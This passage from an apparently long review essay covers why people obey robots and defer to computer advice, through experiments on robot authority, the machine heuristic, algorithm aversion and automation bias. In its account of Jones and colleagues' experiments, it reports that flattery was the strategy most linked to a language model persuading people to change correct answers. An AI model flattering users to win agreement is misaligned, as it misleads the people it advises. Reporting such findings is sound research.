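| Cormier and colleagues: renaming files for 80 minutes | 86% obeyed | 46% obeyed |
| Haring and colleagues: extra practice, civilians | 21.5 minutes | 9.6 to 9.8 minutes |
| Haring and colleagues: extra practice, cadets | 27.6 minutes | 7.8 to 11.4 minutes |
| Grzyb and colleagues: electric shocks | 2 people withdrew | 2 people withdrew |
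| SWPS University: supervised work | 75% obeyed | 63% obeyed |

No robot in the table got more obedience than the human it replaced. In the Manitoba and coaching experiments, robots got roughly a third to a half as much obedience as people did. The two Polish experiments found a smaller gap or none. The difference in stakes does not explain the smaller gap, because one would expect people to be more reluctant to hurt someone for a robot than to rename files for it.

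People who follow a bad instruction in an emergency could get hurt. *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (Schneier, 2016) describes an experiment in which 42 volunteers followed a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. For several others, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then staged an emergency, and people tended to follow the robot again despite these failures.

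This is striking evidence of over-reliance, but probably not of obedience. People leaving a building in an emergency want to know the way out, and nobody was obliged to go where the robot pointed, so any authority it had was mostly epistemic. The volunteers may also have reasoned that somebody responsible for the building had chosen this robot to guide people out, and that a robot that was bad at finding a conference room might still be able to find the exits.

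### Whose orders people were following

In nearly all of these experiments, a human researcher had put the robot in charge. *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (Chang, Rea and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier studies introduced their robots as experimenters or coaches, so the robots' authority came from a person. A participant who keeps renaming files because a robot tells him to may be obeying the university rather than the robot. Similarly, some of Milgram's participants obeyed recorded instructions, but this isn't taken as evidence that people regard tape recorders as authorities.

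Some participants' reactions in the Manitoba experiment support this interpretation. They became nervous or guilty when the robot said it was notifying the lead researcher that the session was over. One begged it not to tell him and apologised for wanting to stop. This participant seems to have been worried about disappointing the researcher, although the apology was to "Jim". The finding that a robot's apparent autonomy made no difference also fits. If people are obeying whoever is behind the robot, it should not matter much whether that person is steering it.

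However, borrowed authority alone does not easily explain the coaching experiments. The experimenter gave the human coach and the robots the same role, and they used the same prompts, so participants who were only obeying the experimenter should have practised for about as long with any coach. Instead, they practised two to three times longer for the human, so a human intermediary adds something that a robot does not. Haring and colleagues suggest that the robots' unhelpful feedback may have undermined their delegated authority, while ordinary social norms protected the human's. People find it awkward to refuse someone sitting next to them, even if she has no right to tell them what to do.

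This explains the human's advantage but does not settle whether the robot's ten minutes were due entirely to the experimenter or partly to the robot itself.

Outside the laboratory, robots without a researcher to introduce them have had mixed success in getting people to comply. Chang and colleagues cite a robot that people ignored when it asked them to keep a safe distance from one another, and cases of children abusing robots that had made requests of them. A patrolling robot discouraged people from taking food, but less than a human who sat quietly. These examples suggest that a robot has little authority of its own, though people in public places also ignore many requests from other people.

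Chang and colleagues tried to create authority through behaviour alone. They showed 942 people in Taiwan videos of a robot museum guide and asked them to imagine being the visitor. One version of the robot gave short answers and moved predictably. The other chatted freely, varied the timing of its replies and commented on things happening behind it, as if someone might be watching through it. Participants agreed to slightly more of the second robot's four requests, an average of 3.53 compared with 3.42, but felt slightly less authority in the room. Across the whole sample, though, participants who felt more authority agreed to more requests.

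Participants only imagined agreeing, so their answers are weak evidence about behaviour. About 98% agreed to donate 1,000 yen to robot research, while only 68% agreed to walk with the robot to its charger. Presumably far fewer would have donated actual money. Their comments are more useful. Many said they had the right to refuse, regardless of the robot's authority. Some said the robot had authority because it represented the museum, which fits De George's view that the authority of a thing belongs to the people behind it.

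### Separating the robot from the researcher

A few experiments have kept a robot in the room and varied its authority, with conflicting results. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg and Wagner, 2025) reviews some of them. In one, people complied more with a robot they perceived as having greater authority than the experimenter. In another, people working with both a human and a robot were influenced more by whichever had authority. A third found that people may not accept a robot's authority to punish them.

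The University of Toronto paper *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* describes an experiment that suggests the opposite. A humanoid robot called Pepper helped 32 volunteers with simple tasks, such as memorising and recalling a sequence. Some volunteers dealt only with Pepper, which acted as the experimenter, while others had a human experimenter. Pepper was more persuasive with a human experimenter present, when it had less formal authority. Perhaps people dislike taking direction from a robot, as the title implies. But the human experimenter may have reassured them that somebody competent was in charge of the robot. The experiment also tested persuasion rather than obedience, and a helpful colleague can be more persuasive than a boss.

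Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Height*, partly removed the researcher from the situation. The researcher told 44 students that an experiment was finished, then left the room to fetch their course credits. A robotic service table rolled in, carrying a tablet with an invitation to fill in a 300-question questionnaire. The table had no face or voice, but 32 of the 44 students picked up the tablet, though they could stop after every 25 questions. They were still in a robotics laboratory waiting for the researcher to return, and many probably guessed whose questionnaire it was. The invitation was also only a request, so the students who agreed were being obliging and not necessarily obedient.

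A better experiment would independently vary whether a human or a robot tells participants to continue and whether the researcher has put that speaker in charge. Milgram made a similar comparison between an ordinary man whom the experimenter had appointed and one whom he had not. In the new experiment, everyone would do the same dull task, with half of the participants hearing the prompts from a human assistant and half from a robot. All speakers would use the same words, so that the appointed ones would not also give clearer directions, as Milgram's appointed man did.

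Before leaving, the researcher would tell half of each group that the assistant or robot decides when the session ends. She would tell the others that it is there for a different project, has no authority over this one and cannot report what they do. A fifth group would work without prompts, which would measure how long people continue of their own accord.

If participants stopped as early as the group without prompts once the robot had lost the researcher's backing, its authority would have come from the researcher. If they still continued for longer, the robot would have some influence of its own. Politeness or surprise could have the same effect, so the researchers would then need to ask participants whether they thought the robot had a right to direct them. The robot could also be compared with the unappointed human, who would show how much people obey someone merely for being a person.

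This study would need about 90 people in each group, or roughly 450 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 50% of participants obeyed an appointed robot and 30% obeyed an unappointed one. Haring and colleagues analysed 151 people across their two studies.

### Whether the robot has to look human

The coaching experiments are the clearest test of appearance, because the robots shared a synthetic voice and a script. On a scale from 0 to 100 for human-likeness, the Nao scores about 46, Baxter 27 and the modified Roomba less than 1. Among the robots, the cadets practised longest for the Roomba, but the differences were small enough to be chance. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard errors suggests that the Nao's human shape is unlikely to have added much more than a minute of practice compared with the Roomba in that group. The cadets practised nearly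 19 minutes longer for the human coach than for the Nao.

Geiskkovitch and colleagues also found that the robot's body had no effect on obedience, and McClurg and Wagner cite other experiments with the same result. However, in Agrawal and Williams's *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot* and related research, people complied more often with a robot security guard when they perceived it as more human-like. This research compares people's impressions of a robot rather than different robots, and people may have found the robot more human-like because they had obeyed it.

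Size does not help robots much either. Baxter was added to the coaching study partly because a larger robot might seem more imposing, but people did less extra practice for it than for either of the other two. Faber and colleagues tested whether people would comply more with a taller table, as they tend to with taller people, but students answered more questions for the 95 cm version than for the 132 cm one.

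None of these robots could pass for a person, so the norms that made the human coach so effective might still help a convincing android or a lifelike face on a screen. Otherwise, a more human shape seems to add little. This matters for Cummings's argument because most decision support systems have no body. If people obey machines mainly because an institution has told them to, these systems would not need one to be obeyed.

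## Why people treat computer displays as authoritative

Most decision support systems only present information, for example that an object is a missile or that a patient will probably die. They don't give orders, as a robot does when it tells someone to keep renaming files. Any authority they have is therefore epistemic, and it shows when people believe the information without checking it.

Researchers have proposed four main explanations. People may believe that machines are accurate and impartial. They may want to avoid the effort of checking. They may respond to computers as they respond to other people. Or they may mistake a system whose workings they cannot see for an independent agent. Which explanation is correct matters for Cummings's argument because people can save effort without deferring to the computer.

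### Four kinds of credibility

In *Credibility and Computing Technology* (1999), Shawn Tseng and B. J. Fogg define credibility as believability, which depends mainly on how trustworthy and expert a source seems. Because credibility is a perception, a bad program can be highly credible. They distinguish four kinds of credibility by where the belief comes from. All four can apply to a single screen, such as one on which a program like APACHE shows an intensive care doctor that her patient has an 87.5% risk of death.

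| Kind of credibility | What it rests on | The doctor's reason for believing the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Presumed | General assumptions about computers | Computers calculate correctly and have no favourites |
| Reputed | What third parties report | The hospital's experts approved the program |
| Surface | A quick look | The page is tidy and the figure has a decimal place |
| Experienced | First-hand use | Its estimates for earlier patients turned out about right |

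Presumed credibility is a general belief about computers, which the doctor held before she saw this program and would bring to a different one. Surface credibility is her response to this program's interface, so a designer could change it quickly. Cummings's advice to designers mostly concerns what users see on the screen, so it can do little to change what they already think of computers.

Experience ought to correct the other three, but in this case it may not. If doctors withdraw treatment because the estimate predicts a poor outcome, the patient will die and the estimate will look right even if it was wrong.

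Tseng and Fogg found little support for the idea that people are in awe of computers. Many writers had asserted it, but in the studies that tested it, people considered computers no more credible than human experts, and sometimes less.

### The belief that machines are accurate and impartial

S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State, uses the term "machine heuristic" for the rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people. In his account, people who already hold this belief apply it instead of examining the case, but only when something on the interface reminds them that they are dealing with a machine.

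In *Machine Heuristic* (2019), Sundar and Jinyoung Kim had 160 people look for a plane ticket with the help of a human or machine chat agent, which then requested their credit card details. People who strongly believed in the rule of thumb that machines are more trustworthy than humans were more willing to give their details to the machine. Among those who did not believe in it, the type of agent made no difference. Participants only reported what they intended to do, according to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*. The experiment also concerned privacy, and someone may trust a machine to keep her card number private without trusting it to diagnose her illness.

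There is better evidence that people consider machines impartial. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) gave 84 people advice from either a human adviser or an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a case. Participants thought the expert systems more objective and rational, even though the arguments were the same. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), participants rated how a typical AI or a typical person makes decisions, on a scale from 1 for feeling to 9 for reason. The AI averaged 8.35 and the person 4.33, but a decision based entirely on reason can still be wrong. In a later study in the same paper, people who thought they were bargaining against an AI adapted by playing more as economic theory recommends, which doesn't show that they would believe what an AI told them.

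Belief in machines' accuracy may also affect how people see human experts. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* describes a study in which 135 adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex" and could get a second opinion from an AI assistant. When the assistant disagreed with Dr. Alex, participants felt more uncertain about the recommendation, especially if they believed that machines are more accurate and objective than people. But Dr. Alex was a chatbot playing a doctor, and not everyone found it human-like, so some participants may have thought two machines were disagreeing. The researchers measured participants' impressions but did not test whether anyone would turn down the therapy.

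*Social influences in the digital era* (Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini, 2022) tested whether people move towards a human's answer or an AI's. In the study, 156 people looked at pictures of 138 to 288 white dots, for seven seconds each, and estimated the number. They then saw one estimate from a "human being" and one from an "artificial intelligence", and guessed again. One estimate was 15% too high and the other 15% too low, and the researchers swapped which source gave the high one between groups. Participants' new guesses were closer to the AI's estimate. Since both sources were equally wrong, the preference must have come from what participants believed about them.

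The same researchers then asked 102 people how well certain concepts described evocative images, and this time participants moved towards the human. The general belief is therefore narrower than the machine heuristic suggests. People seem to think machines are good at counting, and they apply this belief when a task looks like counting.

Another version of the belief is the perfect automation schema, the expectation that automated systems perform almost without error. It explains why people start with high trust in a machine and why they may lose it abruptly. People expect colleagues to make mistakes, but a mistake by a supposedly perfect machine contradicts the reason for trusting it. The schema also implies that people will trust a system even if all they know about it is that it is automated.

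In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Madhavan had forty students search 400 X-ray images of luggage for knives, with an automated aid that was right 70% of the time in one half of the task and 90% in the other. Some students received no details about the aid. Others learned how it worked, and that it was new and had yet to establish its credibility. The informed students trusted the aid more than the uninformed students did, although the warning should have reduced their trust. In the less reliable half, they agreed with it 74% of the time when it reported no knife, compared with 63% among the uninformed. They also agreed more with its alarms, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

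Madhavan considered the informed students' use of the aid more appropriate. That judgment is doubtful for the aid's alarms, because only a fifth of the bags contained a knife. If the aid missed knives and raised false alarms at the same rate, an alarm was right only about 37% of the time when the aid was 70% reliable. The technical description may simply have made the aid sound impressive, despite the warning that came with it.

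The belief that machines are accurate also fails to explain why people reject some of their recommendations. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants used an AI's predictions to help them judge whether people were lying, and wrongly rejected many of its confident accusations. Those who thought they were better than the AI departed further from its scores. If people generally considered machines accurate and impartial, one might expect them to welcome help with a task that human prejudice can so easily affect. Perhaps they regard spotting a liar as a human skill, or are reluctant to call someone a liar because a computer did.

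### The saving of effort

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka favoured the explanation that automation bias comes from people trying to save effort. They saw the computer's answer as a shortcut that spares people from gathering and weighing information.

*User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (Dijkstra, 1999) provides the clearest evidence that people can accept a computer's advice with little mental effort. The study used the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion in which people either study a message's arguments or rely on simpler cues such as its source. Participants judged cases using an expert system that gave incorrect advice. Thirty-six agreed with it every time, and 35 disagreed at least once. Those who always agreed reported less mental effort, thought the cases were easier and remembered less about them. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the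 advice and had just trusted the system.

Half the participants never disagreed with the advice. Participants' own answers determined which of the two groups they were in, so the low effort may not have caused the agreement. Someone who finds the advice convincing has less to think about and will probably say afterwards that the case was easy.

A desire to save effort alone also cannot explain why people agreed, because rejecting advice without reading it is as easy as accepting it. Lazy users will accept the computer's answer only if they already expect it to be right, or at least more likely to be right than a guess. This belief in the machine's accuracy can be as modest as "it's usually right."

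Professionals also fail to check. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) studied 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians as they diagnosed cases with an AI system that gave both correct and incorrect advice. Part of the evidence came from having them think aloud. Wrong diagnoses often resulted from physicians failing to monitor their own reasoning, which seems to reflect inattention more than awe of the system.

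People sometimes accept more from a computer when it demands more of their attention. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave participants 30 difficult two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then advice on five of them from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In one experiment, some participants discussed each of the five questions with the model, while others saw only a message from "the LLM Assistant" saying which answer was supposedly correct. The last of the five was always a question the participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the advice on it was always wrong. The conversations changed 42% of participants' answers to that question, and the bare messages changed 17%. A wish to save effort probably doesn't explain this difference, since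 reading the bare message took less effort than a conversation.

The difference between those figures probably reflects persuasion, since the conversations contained arguments and the messages did not. Persuasion is not authority on Arendt's definition, so the 17% is more relevant to Cummings's premise. Jones and colleagues estimated that only about 3% would have switched by chance, so perhaps one person in seven gave up a confident, correct answer on the computer's word alone. Most people did not defer. Because the experiment did not test messages without arguments from a human, we can't tell whether those who did were deferring to a computer or would have deferred to anyone who seemed sure.

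### Social responses to computers

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people automatically apply social rules to computers. Language, turn-taking and a familiar role such as tutor are enough to prompt this response, even in people who would find it absurd to be polite to a machine. In their best-known experiment, participants worked with a tutoring computer and then evaluated it. They rated it higher when they answered on that same computer than when they used a different one or a paper form, apparently out of politeness.

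If people apply social rules to computers, they may also apply the rules they use for experts. Tseng and Fogg describe an experiment in which merely labelling a technology a "specialist" made people consider it more credible than one labelled a "generalist". But politeness is a poor model for this kind of authority, because people can be polite to someone without believing what they say.

Social psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people follow others who may know the answer, from normative influence, where people go along to avoid rejection. Riva and colleagues review an experiment in which people ranked ten artworks by importance, discussed them with a non-human agent and could then revise their rankings. The agent influenced the rankings by offering information but not by applying social pressure. This suggests that people follow machines mainly because they believe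 the machines are competent.

Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment is also hard to explain by social rules alone. Participants discussed the questions with either a language model or another participant, and the researchers described both only as "an advisor". The model persuaded people 83% of the time and the humans 65%. If people merely treated the model as a person, it should have had no advantage over the human advisors. But its messages were about four times longer and it was probably better at physics, so its advantage may not have come from being a machine.

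When asked afterwards, about half of the participants who had a human adviser guessed that they had been talking to an AI. They were no more likely to have been persuaded than those who guessed correctly. This also counts against the machine heuristic, since a belief that machines are superior should have made the supposed AI more persuasive. The evidence is limited because the arguments participants had already heard may have influenced their guesses.

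Social responses probably played some part in these conversations. Across the four experiments, flattery was the persuasive strategy most associated with success, and it is hard to see why flattery from a machine would work unless people responded to it socially. But flattery makes an adviser likeable, which is different from making it authoritative. The theory also explains little about why people believe bare displays, such as a radar symbol or a percentage, which involve no flattery or conversation.

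### Workings that users cannot see

Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied airline pilots' use of flight computers in the 1990s. These computers could change what the aircraft was doing without an immediate instruction from the pilots, and their displays explained little about why. Sarter and Woods thought this combination made the automation look like an agent with intentions of its own. A user who sees a system act but cannot see how it decides may assume that it knows something.

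Many people act as though an AI can predict their choices. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants could take both of two boxes or only Box B. Box A contained $1, and Box B contained either $3 or nothing. Participants learned that an AI had already predicted their choice and that Box B contained the $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take it alone. The contents could no longer change, so taking both boxes would always pay $1 more than taking only Box B. Yet in the second study, between 42% and 45% of participants took only Box B, compared with 15% when the researchers said that a random process had determined the contents.

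The participants knew nothing about the supposed AI's accuracy, and no AI made the predictions. Naito and Shirado conclude that over 40% of people treated the AI as a "predictive authority" on their own behaviour. That figure is too high, because some people also took only Box B when there was no prediction. The AI label accounts for roughly 15 percentage points in the first study and 30 in the second.

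Participants' own estimates cast further doubt on the conclusion. On average, they thought the AI's predictions were about 62% accurate. At that accuracy, even a participant who treats her choice as evidence of what the AI predicted should take both boxes, because she can expect $2.14 from both (0.62 × $1 + 0.38 × $4) and $1.86 from Box B alone (0.62 × $3). This reasoning favours Box B alone only when accuracy is above about 67%. People who took one box also had similar beliefs about the AI's accuracy to those who took both. The label clearly changed what people did, but it is less clear that it did so by convincing them that the AI could foresee their choices.

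Hidden workings alone cannot explain the result either. Participants could not see inside the AI or the random generator, but they did not treat the generator as though it knew them. Their existing associations with the word "AI" seem to have made the difference. Similarly, most people could not explain how a pocket calculator works and rarely consider that it might be wrong, but they don't think of it as an agent.

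Research on explaining systems to users is also inconsistent. Tseng and Fogg cite one study in which knowing more about a computer made people find it less credible, as the explanation predicts, and others in which it had the opposite effect. Knowing more also made Madhavan's luggage screeners find their system more credible.

### Exact figures and tidy displays

The 87.5% on the intensive care screen looks more precise than it is. If it comes from 200 similar patients, of whom 175 died, sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 92%. There is further uncertainty about how closely this patient resembles the others. The screen doesn't show the doctor either uncertainty.

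A symbol can hide uncertainty more completely than a number can. An anti-radiation missile symbol like the one the Patriot crew saw presumably looks the same whether an object fits the missile's description closely or barely. The software has to set a cutoff between missile and aircraft, and the display shows only which side the object is on.

There is some evidence that displayed confidence affects how much people check a computer's recommendations. In *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making*, participants could examine information about a network's performance before accepting or rejecting a computer's diagnosis of its faults. The higher the confidence figure the computer displayed, the less information they examined and the more often they accepted its diagnosis. They therefore also accepted more wrong diagnoses when the figure was high.

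This behaviour would be sensible if the confidence figure were accurate, because checking takes time and a diagnosis with 95% confidence needs less checking than one with 60%. It becomes a problem when the program reports high confidence in a wrong diagnosis. People seem likely to believe "87.5%" more readily than "about seven in eight", but the experiment did not test this, because it varied how high the confidence was, not how precisely the computer expressed it.

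Research on the appearance of interfaces has mostly measured impressions. Tseng and Fogg describe laboratory experiments in which cool colours and a balanced layout made an interface seem more trustworthy, but these do not establish that anybody followed worse advice because of the colours. Dijkstra and colleagues found that participants thought a problem was easier when they both believed the advice came from an expert system and saw it presented as formal rules. If a problem seems easier than it is, people have less reason to check the answer. A general belief about computers and the look of one display apparently worked together, so it is difficult to say how much of the effect a designer could remove by changing the display.

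### Why people abandon some algorithms and prefer others

People easily give up on computers, which is odd if they regard them as authoritative. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported experiments in which people could bet on an algorithm's forecasts or a human's, for example about how well business school applicants would do. People who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

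In a 2019 study, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked participants to make estimates, such as a person's weight from a photograph, and then showed them advice. Participants adjusted their estimates more when they thought the advice came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people. The researchers called this preference algorithm appreciation. It was weaker when participants had to choose between the algorithm's judgment and their own.

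The two findings are compatible, since Dietvorst's participants became averse to algorithms after seeing errors and Logg's had seen none. Jones and colleagues' experiments support this explanation, because trust in the model began high and fell only when people could see that it was wrong. In their first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. By the final question, on which they were very unsure, a model that had been right four times persuaded 95% of them, while one that had been wrong four times persuaded 61%. In the second, participants never learned the correct answers, and the figures were 90% and 89%.

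Yet many people still relied on machines that made errors. A model that had been wrong four times out of four still persuaded most people who were unsure of the answer. When the researchers repeated the test with answers that participants were confident about, it persuaded only 21%. Tseng and Fogg report that drivers did not dismiss a car navigation system with an error rate as high as 30%. In a five-round version of the box experiment, the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes, and anyone who took only Box B got nothing. Even so, 31% took only Box B in the last round. These results do not fit the perfect automation schema, under which trust should collapse once a machine makes an error.

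People may still judge machines more harshly than humans for their mistakes. In the comparison with human advisers, a language model that had been right on all four earlier questions persuaded people 90% of the time, compared with 55% for one that had been right on only two. The equivalent figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%. Errors therefore reduced the model's influence much more than a person's, but the model's influence was also higher to begin with. Even with two errors, it persuaded people about as often as a human with a perfect record.

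The type of task also matters. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with about 82,000 participants, found that people preferred AI when they considered it more capable than humans and saw no need for the decision to consider someone's individual circumstances. MIT Sloan's examples of such tasks are predicting a product's sales and estimating a painting's period. If either condition was missing, people preferred humans. The preference for AI was small, with an effect size of 0.27. In a simple comparison of two groups, a random person assessing an AI would have about a 58% chance of responding more favourably than one assessing a human, where 50% would mean no preference. The preference for humans was nearly twice as large, at 0.50.

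Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), found that consumers were slightly averse to AI on average. This aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and had nearly disappeared in the most recent ones. The two reviews have conflicting findings on robots. *Not all AI is created equal* reports that consumers responded most negatively to AI with a body, whereas *AI aversion or appreciation?* found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body. The reviews drew on different sets of studies, so the kind of AI may matter less than what the researchers had people do with it.

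*AI aversion or appreciation?* also found that people's stated preference for AI was stronger than the preference shown by their behavior. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, 529 people played a decision game with an intelligent assistant. Those who said they were familiar with the task reported more trust in the assistant but followed its advice less. Trust ratings are therefore poor evidence of whether people follow advice, and much of the research on credibility consists of such ratings.

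Confidence in one's own ability may explain some of this gap. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) studied how people respond when an AI declines to give advice on some questions. When people received no feedback, the effect of these abstentions on their acceptance of the AI's other advice depended on how competent they thought they were, while their actual accuracy made no detectable difference. People may therefore reject good advice because they overrate themselves, or accept bad advice because they underrate themselves, even if they have no particular view of computers.

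People are therefore most likely to prefer a computer's answer when the task looks like calculation, they doubt their own answer, and they have not seen the computer make mistakes. The doctor reading the 87.5% may well meet all three conditions. But most studies of algorithm aversion and appreciation compare an AI with a human, so they measure what people think of AI in general and reveal little about how people respond to the cues in a particular interface.

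## When deferring to a machine is a mistake

Following a computer to a wrong answer is not always overreliance, because any imperfect aid will sometimes mislead people who were right to trust it. The third premise of Cummings's argument is the stronger claim that people who see an interface as an authority accept its recommendations more than its reliability warrants.

A user accepts a machine's recommendations too often if she could expect better results by accepting fewer of them, given the time and information she has. This depends on how accurate the machine is, how accurate she is, and whether she can tell which of the machine's recommendations are wrong.

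### An aid that is better than its user

Suppose a user answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, her aid does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to be wrong when the aid is wrong. Out of 100 questions, on average, both will be right on 72, only the aid on 18, only the user on 8, and neither on 2.

The user and the aid disagree in 26 of 100 cases, and the aid is right in 18 of those, or 69%. Both are right in 72 of the other cases, so if the user always accepts the aid's answer, she will be right 90% of the time. If she looks into each disagreement and picks the right side 80% of the time, her accuracy will rise to 92.8% (72 + 0.8 × 26). If she picks the right side only 60% of the time, it will fall to 87.6%. By Raz's test of legitimacy, then, she should defer to this aid if she would pick the right side in less than 69% of disagreements.

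Picking the right side in 80% of disagreements is much harder than being right 80% of the time. This user's own first answer is right in only 8 of the 26 disagreements, or 31%. To do better than the aid, she needs something more than her first opinion, such as evidence the aid did not have or a sign that its answer is absurd.

Many people don't seem to judge well when to defer to a machine. Medical Economics describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. When people were better than the AI at the task, working together improved the results. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone, as happens when a user who disagrees with the AI picks the right answer only 60% of the time.

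The calculation changes if the user and the aid tend to make the same mistakes, which might happen because they rely on the same sensor or some cases are hard for everybody. The table keeps their accuracy at 80% and 90% and varies only how often their errors coincide.

| In 100 cases | Independent errors | Some shared errors | Aid errs only where the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 76 | 80 |
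| Only the aid right | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Only the user right | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Aid's share of correct answers when they disagree | 69% | 78% | 100% |
| Chance that an answer they agree on is right | 97% | 93% | 89% |

The more the user's errors coincide with the aid's, the stronger the case for deferring to the aid when they disagree. Their agreement also becomes weaker evidence that they are right. In the last column, the user can never catch the aid in a mistake, so asking her to check its work adds only the appearance of a second opinion.

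These figures count all errors equally. Suppose instead that missing a cancer is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. The aid reports no cancer, but the doctor suspects one. If the aid has a 69% chance of being right, accepting its answer carries a 31% chance of missing a cancer, and overriding it carries a 69% chance of an unnecessary biopsy. If an unnecessary biopsy counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 3.1 units for accepting and 0.69 for overriding, so the doctor should override the aid even though it is probably right. If the aid reports cancer and the doctor sees none, she should usually order the biopsy even if she thinks the aid is probably wrong, because under these assumptions a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the chance of cancer is above one in eleven.

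### Measuring how far people follow advice

When the answer is a number, people can accept part of the advice. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's risk of death at 60%, sees the program's estimate of 87.5%, and revises hers to 71%. She has moved 11 of the 27.5 points between the two estimates, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The weight is negative if she moved away from the advice, and undefined if the advice matched her first estimate.

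A weight of 0.4 could be too low, though it may sound suitably cautious. If neither source tends to err in a particular direction and their errors are independent, the best weight on the advice is the user's error variance divided by the sum of both variances. If the doctor's estimates are typically off by 20 points and the program's by 10, the best weight is 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight rises to 1, which means complete deference.

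Averages can also mislead, because a group with an average weight of 0.5 may consist of people who each moved halfway toward the advice, or of equal numbers who adopted it and ignored it. The measure doesn't show why people changed their answers, either. A doctor who found the program's reasons convincing and one who assumed that computers know best can both score 0.4.

The weight of advice and the overall rate of acceptance do not show whether people followed the right advice. Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and two users each accept its answer 90 times. One accepts all 90 right answers and rejects all 10 wrong ones, so she is right every time. The other accepts 81 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so he is right in only 82 cases, fewer than if he had accepted every answer.

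Researchers need to measure acceptance of correct and incorrect advice separately. A warning that makes people reject more incorrect advice may also make them reject more correct advice. Since most aids are right far more often than they are wrong, even a small drop in acceptance of correct advice can cancel the benefit. Experiments on authority cues, such as titles and confident wording, need both measurements too.

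### What the 1999 experiment found

Cummings's main evidence for excessive acceptance was the laboratory experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. She wrote that 39 of the 40 participants committed errors of commission, and wrongly added that they "almost always followed incorrect automated directives".

Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, and had to press buttons whenever a gauge went into a red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of the students had an automated monitor that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the monitor was not completely reliable but that the gauges and other instruments were always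 accurate.

Over 100 events, the monitor gave a wrong directive six times and failed to announce an event six times. On average, students followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives (about 65%) and missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%). Students without a monitor missed 3% of those same events. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) gives the same percentages for the published paper.

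Readers can check Cummings's claim against a bar chart in Skitka's report. The chart covers 39 students, apparently because one dropped out of the analysis.

| Wrong directives followed, out of six | Students |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 2 |
| Two | 7 |
| Three | 6 |
| Four | 5 |
| Five | 9 |
| Six | 9 |

Of the 39 students, 38 made at least one commission error, meaning they followed a wrong directive from the monitor. This is close to Cummings's figure. But only nine followed every wrong directive, and 16 followed half of them or fewer.

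Despite these errors, the students with the monitor did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events compared with 83.7 without it. The monitor was right on 88, so a student who had followed it blindly would have done about as well as the average student who had it. It would have been better to treat each announcement as a prompt to check the gauges, which the students knew to be accurate. By that standard they accepted the monitor's announcements too readily, although checking would have taken attention away from the tracking task.

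It is less clear why the students accepted too many of the monitor's directives. On average they underestimated its accuracy, believing that about 82% of its directives were correct when 94% were. Students who thought it gave more bad directives made fewer commission errors. (Skitka reports the opposite in her text, but she seems to have misread the sign in her table of correlations.) Commission errors correlated most strongly with agreeing that the monitor had allowed students to off-load responsibility for the tasks. The correlation was high, at 0.66, but the students answered after the session and may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

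Aviation Today lists four possible explanations: deference to authority, mental shortcuts, slacking off in a group, and shared responsibility. The experiment could not distinguish between them because the monitor was equally authoritative for everyone who had it.

The same article describes a study of airline pilots that shows people's stated standards may be a poor guide to their behaviour. During a simulated flight, a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that this message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs of one, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

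### Random advice about whom to kill

The students' monitor was usually right, so relying on it had some benefit. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) removed that benefit by having a robot give random advice in a simulated drone war.

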